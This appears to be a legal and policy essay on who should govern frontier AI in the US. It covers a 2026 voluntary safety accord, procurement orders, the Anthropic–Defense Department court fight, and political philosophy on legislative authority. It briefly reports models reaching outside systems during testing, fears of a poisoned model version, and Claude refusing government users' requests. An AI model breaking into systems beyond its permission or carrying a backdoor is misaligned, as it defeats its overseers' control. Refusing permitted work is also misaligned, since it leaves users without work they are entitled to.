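On September 29 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the six companies.

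The accord calls for four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The part about breaking into other systems followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

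The accord has layers similar to those large American companies already have for their financial accounts, but none of the enforcement. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives must certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly false certifications, and a public board inspects the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Company leaders and government officials disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. The accord's text leaves room for putting the measures into laws or regulations later.

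If a company breaks the accord, it faces no fine, and no agency has the job of enforcing it. Outsiders may not even find out, because the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. There are some indirect legal risks:

- The FTC or a state attorney general could sue a company that told customers it had these controls when it didn't.
- Investors could sue over a materially false statement about the controls, which matters more as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

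Both kinds of case require that somebody was misled. A company that announced it was leaving the accord would probably avoid them, however dangerous its next model was. The president could still punish it informally, by favoring its competitors for contracts or scrutinizing its exports more closely. But a president could also do this to a company he disliked that had kept all its promises.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Competitors who agree on when to release products risk breaking antitrust law, and a president's approval doesn't exempt them. Congress gave companies an antitrust defense in the Defense Production Act for certain voluntary agreements made under government supervision.

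### What the procurement statute allows

Purchasing gives a president more leverage than voluntary agreements do, because a supplier that breaks a contract can lose money. The government spends about $750 billion a year on contracts, of which direct payments for chatbots are a tiny part. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their services for $1, presumably to gain users, reputation and the larger contracts that might follow. A threat to stop buying can therefore matter far more to a company than the price of its current contract suggests.

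Congress gave presidents authority over purchasing in the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act. The Act aims at an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. It lets the president prescribe policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out, provided they are consistent with the Act. An order within this authority falls in the Youngstown category where presidential power is strongest, so lawsuits are usually about whether the Act authorizes the order.

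Other statutes restrict how agencies buy, generally by requiring open competition and letting a company protest if it loses a contract unfairly. Agencies must also invite comments on procurement policies that significantly affect suppliers, unless urgent circumstances make that impracticable. Purchasing involves more public procedure than a voluntary agreement, but much less debate than a statute.

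### Where buying becomes regulating

Presidents have often used contracts to change how companies behave, and federal appeals courts have reached mixed results:

| President and year | Condition for contractors | Result in the appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1978 | Follow federal wage and price guidelines | Upheld |
| Clinton, 1995 | Don't permanently replace striking workers | Struck down |
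| George W. Bush, 2001 | Post notices about workers' rights over union dues | Upheld |
| Biden, 2021 | Pay at least $15 an hour | Accepted by two courts, rejected by one |
| Biden, 2021 | Have employees vaccinated against COVID-19 | Blocked by three courts; a fourth accepted it, then withdrew its decision |

In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the case over Jimmy Carter's order, the court required a close enough connection between a president's order and economical, efficient purchasing. Carter's order met this test because lower prices from contractors would save the government money. The judges reasoned that the guidelines weren't compulsory because nobody has a right to a government contract. This is still the best argument for broad presidential power over purchasing.

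*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) limited the president's power to make policy through government purchasing. After bills to stop employers from permanently replacing strikers failed in Congress, Bill Clinton imposed the rule on federal contractors. His lawyers argued that replacing experienced workers makes disputes longer and contractors less reliable. The court found that federal labor law gave employers the right to hire permanent replacements, and that Clinton couldn't take it away through contracts. He had tried to set labor policy for thousands of companies and millions of workers, which went beyond an ordinary customer's concern with its own orders.

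AI developers couldn't make quite the same argument. The court in *Reich* found a conflict with another statute, and no federal statute gives developers a comparable right to release models without a license. The vaccine cases are more useful to developers because they concern the limits of the Procurement Act itself.

Biden's vaccination requirement covered some employees who did no government work but shared a workplace with people who did. His administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, which would make contracts cheaper and more reliable. Three appeals courts thought the requirement probably went beyond the Act, because almost any rule about employees' health could save an employer money. One court worried that a president could use the same reasoning to set a maximum body mass index for contractors' staff.

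The fourth court, in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), accepted the requirement. It reasoned that the president was managing the government's own contracts, so the major questions doctrine didn't apply. Biden soon ended the requirement, the court withdrew its decision because the dispute was over, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

The cases don't set a precise test, but a condition looks legally safer the more closely it concerns the product or service the government is buying. An agency acts like any careful customer when it requires the chatbot it is buying to resist hackers, but it would come closer to regulating if it demanded that the supplier handle all its other products in a certain way.

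### The 2025 order on neutral AI

Trump's main purchasing order on AI is Executive Order 14319 of July 2025. It tells agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

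In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which helps the president direct agencies' spending and purchasing, told agencies to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. Agencies must put the principles into contracts for language models and get basic documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model's capabilities and limits. Users must also have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Under the order, if an agency cancels a contract because a supplier won't fix a violation, the supplier must pay the cost of removing the model. A supplier that knowingly lied about compliance to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

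Earlier instructions, from April 2025, direct agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without permission.

The neutrality order can reasonably be called a procurement measure. Agencies need accurate answers, and the order states a reluctance to regulate models in the private market. The budget office's version also lets suppliers comply largely through disclosure, which is easier to defend than a test of political views.

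Its weakness is that officials have to decide what counts as ideology. A developer may also prefer to sell everyone the same model, so a condition on the government's copy can change what the public gets. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) would help a developer that objected. The justices struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution, because the requirement controlled their speech outside the funded program. An agency can probably choose the answers it wants from its own chatbot, but its legal position would be much weaker if it canceled a contract over the answers of the company's public chatbot.

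The same distinction applies to the licensing example. A president could probably tell agencies to buy only frontier models that had passed a federal test, if the test measured something the government needs. He might instead bar purchases from any developer that released a model without federal approval, even one no agency used. He could argue that an unsafe model might attack government networks and that suppliers should not create that risk. But that reasoning resembles the argument for the vaccination requirement, which most of the appeals courts that considered the requirement rejected.

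### Speed and cooperation, at a price

Voluntary agreements and government purchasing let officials respond to events and adjust thresholds quickly. The June order came less than two months after Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview, and the framework was ready 60 days later. Biden's reporting rule for large models, by contrast, was still unfinished after almost 15 months.

Voluntary cooperation is also a good way for the government to get information. A developer may let government experts examine an unreleased model that it would fight to keep from a regulator that could punish it. Some of that information has to stay secret, because a published list of cyberattack tests could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass them.

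But the need for secrecy doesn't justify hiding the whole framework. Officials could keep the tests secret and still publish who may join, how they choose trusted partners and how a developer can dispute a decision. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Without the text, Congress cannot easily tell whether the framework works or should become law.

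Bargaining power is also uneven and does not always favor the government. The largest developers got the review period cut by two-thirds, and three of them saw a draft of the framework. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly giving some companies a head start. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that companies that decline to take part may be at a disadvantage for federal contracts or selection as trusted partners.

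A company under pressure has some legal protection. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech the officials dislike. The ruling would help a developer told to change its chatbot's political answers or face an export investigation. It would help less if officials were worried about hacking. In either case, it is difficult to prove that a friendly request concealed a threat. Developers that need government licenses and contracts also have good reasons not to sue, although Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that a supplier may refuse the government's terms.

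People outside the agreement have the weakest position. The June order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If a developer skipped the review and criminals used its model to shut down a hospital, the hospital couldn't sue under the order. It could try a negligence claim in state court, but it would have to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. Congress could make such a claim easier by giving victims a right to sue developers that skip a required test, but a president can't create that right by agreement with the companies.

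## Military and surveillance uses: the president, the supplier or Congress

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms for using its AI model Claude, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The two lawsuits that followed concerned contracts, free speech and fair procedure, but the larger disagreement was about who decides what the armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with AI. The president has a stronger claim to authority here than over domestic business, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. But six of the eighteen clauses that list Congress's powers also deal with war and the military.

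### Command and rulemaking

The Constitution lets Congress declare war, raise and pay for armies, maintain a navy and "make Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". Congress may not fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a president must regularly ask it for more money. Broadly, Congress decides what forces and weapons exist and which methods are prohibited, and the president directs the forces.

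The Supreme Court enforced this division as early as 1804, in *Little v. Barreme*. During a naval conflict with France, Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to stop ships sailing from those ports as well. Captain George Little seized a ship leaving a French port, and the Court held him liable for damages because the president's instructions could not legalize a seizure that Congress had not authorized.

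Congress used its rulemaking power again in 2005, when it restricted military interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual. President George W. Bush signed the law but said he would interpret it in line with his authority as commander in chief. The following year the Supreme Court ruled that the military commissions he had set up to try detainees broke rules Congress had made.

Presidents also have some protection from Congress. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law against letting AI choose human targets without an officer's approval would resemble the interrogation rule, and Congress could very probably enact it. If Congress dictated by law which building a particular Air Force drone may strike, it would be trying to run a campaign. It is harder to predict how a court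 would rule on a new review requirement that slowed targeting during a war.

Where Congress has made no rule, the president can decide most military uses of AI. He could adapt the licensing example to the armed forces by letting them use only models that have passed a federal safety test.

### What law and policy already require

No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limit specific to them is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some systems that work under human supervision, such as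 a ship's defenses against incoming missiles, don't need the review.

The law of war also requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids them to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Those duties bind people, and they don't specify how accurate a model must be before a commander may rely on it. The directive comes closer to setting such a standard, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress or inviting public comment.

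Surveillance of Americans is subject to more legal limits. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get a court order before it wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits when the military can enforce civilian law.

Most of these limits concern how the government collects information, but AI mainly changes what it can do with information it already has. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought commercial location data, including data from Americans' phones, and did not think it needed a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. An agency once needed many analysts to follow thousands of people through these kinds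 of records. An AI model could do much of that work, and little in current law addresses that change.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied on the Defense Department's own files and on testimony that neither side disputed. (The administration calls the department the Department of War.)

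Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

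In fall 2025, the Department of Defense and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made a similar clause mandatory for the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

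Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, given the harm a mistake might cause. He argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

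On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Hegseth said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

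The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump said on Truth Social that he was directing every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll.

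The formal paperwork came afterward. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo calling the company a threat to national security. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth used two statutes, which is why there are two court cases. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after senators raised concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued there and in California on March 9.

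### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin blocked the measures temporarily on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August.

**Free speech.** Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael's memorandum cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for raising its risk level, and Hegseth had denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because the two restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the department had called them a security risk until the negotiations became public.

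**Due process.** Anthropic lost its right to compete for federal work and was given a damaging label without a chance to respond first. Lin thought a response would have mattered. The memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But according to undisputed testimony, Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government later said its real concern was a "poisoned" future version, but Lin saw no emergency because the department controls whether to install one.

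**Procurement law.** Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this refers to covert acts, not to openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not explain why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

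Anthropic lost one important argument, based on *Youngstown*, that neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized Trump to order every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. It cited four contracting statutes only in passing and did not sue over a violation of any of them. Under a 1994 Supreme Court decision, a claim that a president exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded any power the Constitution gave him, and Lin found that brief references to the statutes and to Congress's control of spending weren't enough.

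The failure of that claim doesn't establish that a president may ban a supplier across the government, and a company with a fuller argument might do better. But Trump was telling his own staff what to stop using, and a president has far more control over them than over private steel mills like the ones Truman took over. Lin stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's directive because it punished speech, a narrower ground than a lack of presidential power.

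She also wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, and her ruling still allows that. The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but doesn't give it a right to remain a supplier.

The government had appealed the March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

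### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

In the second case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while they considered it. They weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases. At the hearing in May, two of them emphasized AI's unpredictability. Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

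On September 25 the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, found ample evidence of a risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. Katsas acknowledged that an unconstrained model might pick the wrong targets for lethal force. But he wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance that danger against the danger of a model that refuses to work, according to the excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

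The evidence for the risk looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive asked another contractor a question, and Amodei then assured the department that the company had no objection.

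| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which statute? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Can open contract terms create a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What happens to the measures? | The designation, the ban on contractors' dealings and the government-wide ban are unlawful | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

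The rulings conflict less on the statutes than the table suggests, because Congress worded the two laws differently. The 2010 law requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system. The 2018 act has no adversary in its definition, and its list of dangers ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Katsas read "manipulate" to mean controlling something skillfully, with or without a bad motive. The question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

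Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, pointing out that on the majority's reading a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. She thought the words before "manipulate", which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", show that Congress meant deceptive and hostile acts. The majority can answer that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item and could have applied it to all of them. Henderson still has the better argument, because the majority's reading makes almost any license that limits how a customer uses software a potential threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

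The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Katsas reasoned that the department had kept negotiating even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and Amodei had published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin had reasoned similarly but reached the opposite result, since Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its advocacy. Katsas's explanation fits the department's decision to stop using Claude itself, because Hegseth's threat on February 24 depended on the contract term. But it doesn't explain why boot suppliers or housing officials should have to stop using Claude. Lin's explanation fits those measures better.

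On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

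### Should elected commanders control every lawful use?

The administration holds that a company may not have what Hegseth called "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but can't become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). He adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

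Much of this argument is sensible. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and an officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. The department's best evidence is Michael's claim that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer who had to make such a call during an attack might see it as an obstacle.

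The position justifies buying from another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed, and perhaps telling contractors not to build Claude into weapons, but it does not justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude. Hegseth's threat to compel supply under the Defense Production Act was also hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was too dangerous to use.

The word "lawful" also limits the department less than it seems to. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department normally judges what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and a court might never review its opinion. Where Congress has passed no rule, as with most AI analysis of purchased data, the clause adds no limit. Arguments against a private veto also do not apply to a public law. If Congress prohibited a use, it would no longer be lawful, and Thayer's own principle that accountable officials should set the terms of war would be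 satisfied.

### What a supplier can and can't protect

The practical case for Anthropic's position is that developers know their models' failures better than their customers do, and nobody benefits if a model fires at the wrong people because its maker kept quiet about a flaw. The moral case is that a company should be free not to take part in a use it thinks is wrong. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

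Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, observes that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then decide which missions it could fly. But the Air Force would want to be warned if the jet broke up above a certain speed. Anthropic's restriction on using Claude in autonomous weapons was largely a warning of this kind, and better models might one day make it unnecessary. Its restriction on surveillance was closer to choosing missions, because Anthropic would presumably still object even if Claude could monitor millions of Americans without an error.

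That objection may be right, but a contract is a poor way to protect the public. Its terms bind only the customer who signs, and a company can drop them when it gets a new chief executive or runs short of money. The department also has other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement during the department's break with Anthropic. As Rozenshtein says, if Anthropic holds firm, the government will get AI without those limits from another company.

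He also asks supporters of Anthropic to imagine the politics reversed, with a future president who wants to drop xAI because it refused to let agencies use its model for civil rights enforcement. He argues that anyone who would want that president to be free to do so must give the current president the same freedom with Anthropic.

The right to refuse is still worth protecting, within these limits. The public learned from Amodei's refusal that the Pentagon wanted these two uses left open, a fact that might otherwise have stayed in a contract few people would ever read. Fewer suppliers will disclose such demands if the government can punish them for it.

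### Rules from Congress

Rozenshtein thinks both sides have a point but that neither should settle the question. A defense secretary and a chief executive were bargaining over surveillance and autonomous weapons with no public say, and their bargain would last only until one of them left. A statute would bind the department regardless of which company supplied the model or who was president. He suggests that Congress specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions, decide what companies must or must not build into them, and require more public reporting.

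Congress has a convenient place to do this, because it passes a large defense policy bill every year. So far it has used those bills mainly to keep itself informed:

- **Fiscal year 2024:** The defense secretary must tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09.
- **Fiscal year 2025:** The department must report regularly, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress also declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that human beings carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.
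- **Fiscal year 2026:** The department must notify Congress when it waives a review under the directive. It must also set up a team to assess the AI models it uses.

None of these provisions bars the military from using AI for a particular purpose, apart from what the nuclear policy implies. In February 2026, Rozenshtein also found some reporting duties and governance structures but no substantive rules on which military applications are allowed. The reports are still useful, because members can't regulate weapons they don't know about. But a secretary who deleted the directive's requirement of human judgment would only have to notify Congress, not get its consent.

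The administration's best reply to Rozenshtein is that war changes faster than statutes do. If an enemy launched a thousand drones at once, a ban on autonomous targeting could leave human crews unable to respond in time. A crude rule could get soldiers killed, and Congress could take months to repeal it. Rozenshtein concedes that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian and military casualties in some situations, and that AI analysis of public information may reveal real threats.

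The need for speed is a reason to write the rule carefully, and Congress could start from the Pentagon's own directive. The directive already treats defenses against incoming missiles differently from weapons that seek out people, and it allows waivers in urgent cases. If Congress put those distinctions into law, a secretary could still grant a waiver but could not quietly abolish the rule. Speed is a much weaker argument when it comes to domestic surveillance. Agencies rarely have to start analyzing the movements of millions of Americans within minutes, and the 1978 surveillance law already lets officials act first in an emergency and get the court's approval afterward.

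A more serious doubt is whether Congress would enforce what it wrote. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic, and why they were inadequate. He sent six identical letters that discussed neither. The committees asked for nothing more, and the omission had consequences only because Anthropic sued and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted it against him. People under secret surveillance usually don't know they have grounds to sue. A law on AI surveillance would therefore need someone outside the department to approve or inspect the surveillance, as judges already do for wiretaps.

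## Who has the better democratic claim to decide

Congress let Hegseth's six incomplete letters pass without complaint, so a reader may wonder why it should have the last word on AI. Its right to decide is a separate question from how well it decides, which depends partly on speed and expertise. A person or body has a democratic claim to decide if people who lose out still have good reason to accept its authority, even when they think it chose badly.

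Licensing is a useful example because reasonable people disagree about it. Developers would face the same duty whether a president imposed the license by order or Congress passed a statute with the same wording, but they might owe one more respect than the other.

### Locke on who may make laws

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Second Treatise* (1689), argued roughly as follows:

1. Nobody may make laws for other people without their consent.
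2. A people consents by setting up a legislature and choosing who sits in it.
3. The legislature holds this power in trust, so it cannot pass the power on to anyone else.
4. Therefore nobody outside the legislature can make a law, however good the rule may be.

Locke also thought rulers should govern by published, standing laws, with "one Rule for Rich and Poor", not by sudden decrees. A president who could create a license by executive order could rewrite it the next week for a favored developer. Locke trusted assemblies more when their members regularly went home and lived under the laws they had made.

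The Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, so by Locke's argument the people have not consented to the licensing order. That conclusion would not hold in a country whose people had chosen to let a president legislate. Taken literally, Locke's argument would also rule out much of the delegation to agencies that American courts allow.

In his chapter on prerogative, Locke also accepted that legislators cannot foresee everything, and that the executive may act for the public good where the law gives no direction, until the legislature can meet and deal with the matter. Like Chief Justice Vinson's dissent in the steel case, this would support a temporary hold on an AI model but not a permanent licensing system.

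### Madison on divided power

In *Federalist* 47, a newspaper essay defending the proposed Constitution, James Madison wrote that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was the "very definition of tyranny", even if whoever held it had been elected.

In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Madison explained how to prevent this. He reasoned that people with power tend to extend it, and that elections are the main safeguard but not a sufficient one, so a government also needs "auxiliary precautions". He thought the best precaution was to give rival officials both the legal means and a personal motive to resist each other. It follows that whoever enforces a rule should not also be able to write it alone.

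A president who created a licensing system by executive order would set the standard and could direct and fire the officials who applied it. A developer that had criticized the president would need that president's permission to release its next model. Judge Lin's finding that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism suggests that the risk of retaliation is realistic. If Congress wrote the standard, the president would still run the licensing system but could not lawfully change the standard for one company.

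Madison expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers and strengthen the executive. He also accepted that branches could share some of each other's work, so his argument doesn't rule out agencies writing rules under a statute. But he wrote before presidents routinely made policy by directive and used the veto to protect it. His reasoning now seems to support more checks on the president than he expected to need.

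### Waldron on disagreement and voting

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended legislatures in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). His argument, adapted to this question, goes like this:

1. People disagree sincerely about justice and the public good, and more discussion will not end the disagreement.
2. They need a common rule anyway.
3. A fair procedure gives everyone's opinion equal weight and doesn't ask the losers to pretend they agreed.
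4. An elected assembly comes close to this when its many members argue openly and then vote.
5. Therefore the losers have a reason to respect its laws that they would not have for one person's decision.

Some people believe a frontier model could help terrorists kill millions. Others believe that delaying such a model would cost lives by slowing medical research. In Congress, both groups would have members arguing for them. The roll call would record how many voted each way, whereas an executive order normally records only the winning view.

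Waldron mostly had judges in mind, but presidents, unlike federal judges, have to win elections. A defender of the licensing order could say that a presidential election also lets every citizen take part. But voters in that election choose between a few candidates who differ on hundreds of subjects, whereas members of Congress voting on a licensing bill are voting on licensing.

### Hamilton and Kagan on a president everyone can blame

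Alexander Hamilton argued in *Federalist* 70 (1788) that a single executive suits a republic because voters can see who is responsible. A group of executives, he thought, tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Elena Kagan applied a similar idea to modern agencies in "Presidential Administration" (2001), the article that Chief Justice Roberts later quoted against her side. She was then a law professor who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House. Put together, their case is:

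1. Power is democratic when voters can see who uses it and can remove that person.
2. The whole country elects the president, while each member of Congress answers to one state or district.
3. Agencies will make many decisions whatever Congress writes, so the alternative to presidential control is often control by officials few voters could name.
4. Therefore the president should direct how agencies use their discretion.

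Suppose Congress passed a licensing statute and left the safety standard to the commerce secretary. If a licensed model then shut down a power grid, members of Congress could blame the secretary, the other chamber or the other party. A president who had publicly set the standard could not avoid the blame so easily. Voters could also expect the president to consider the whole country, while a senator might care most about data centers in one state.

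This is a good argument for presidential control once Congress has passed a law, but a much weaker one for an order without a statute behind it. Kagan was discussing how to read statutes that delegate power to agencies, and she accepted that Congress could limit the president's control. Hamilton wanted energy in the executive, but he wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit" because disagreement encourages careful thought.

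### Posner and Vermeule on political checks

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further, arguing that the legal checks Madison designed have largely failed because Congress is slow and delegates broadly, and judges defer to presidents in emergencies. In their view, presidents are still limited by elections, parties, the press and the need for public trust. A president who wants that trust may accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing political opponents or an independent commission. On this account, a president who licensed models by order would be far from a dictator, since an unpopular license would hurt the president politically.

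Trump called off the signing of his AI security order in May 2026 even though nobody had gone to court, which gives the theory some support. But the reported pressure came from industry and from worries about China, so political checks may mainly help people with access to the White House. The theory also explains what restrains presidents better than it explains why anyone should treat a president's rule as law. A company might obey an order only because it fears losing contracts, whether or not the president had the right to give it.

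### The Senate, lobbying, parties and mandates

Congress falls well short of Waldron's ideal of equal weight. At the 2020 census California had about 69 times as many people as Wyoming, yet each state has two senators. The 26 smallest states can supply a Senate majority with about 18% of the population. The same imbalance can protect a president. The 17 smallest states have 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto:

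- 24.6 million ÷ 331 million ≈ 7% of the population.

This is an extreme case, because small states don't vote as a bloc. Wyoming and Vermont, the two least populous, rarely agree on partisan issues. The Electoral College, which formally chooses the president, also gives small states extra weight, though much less than the Senate does.

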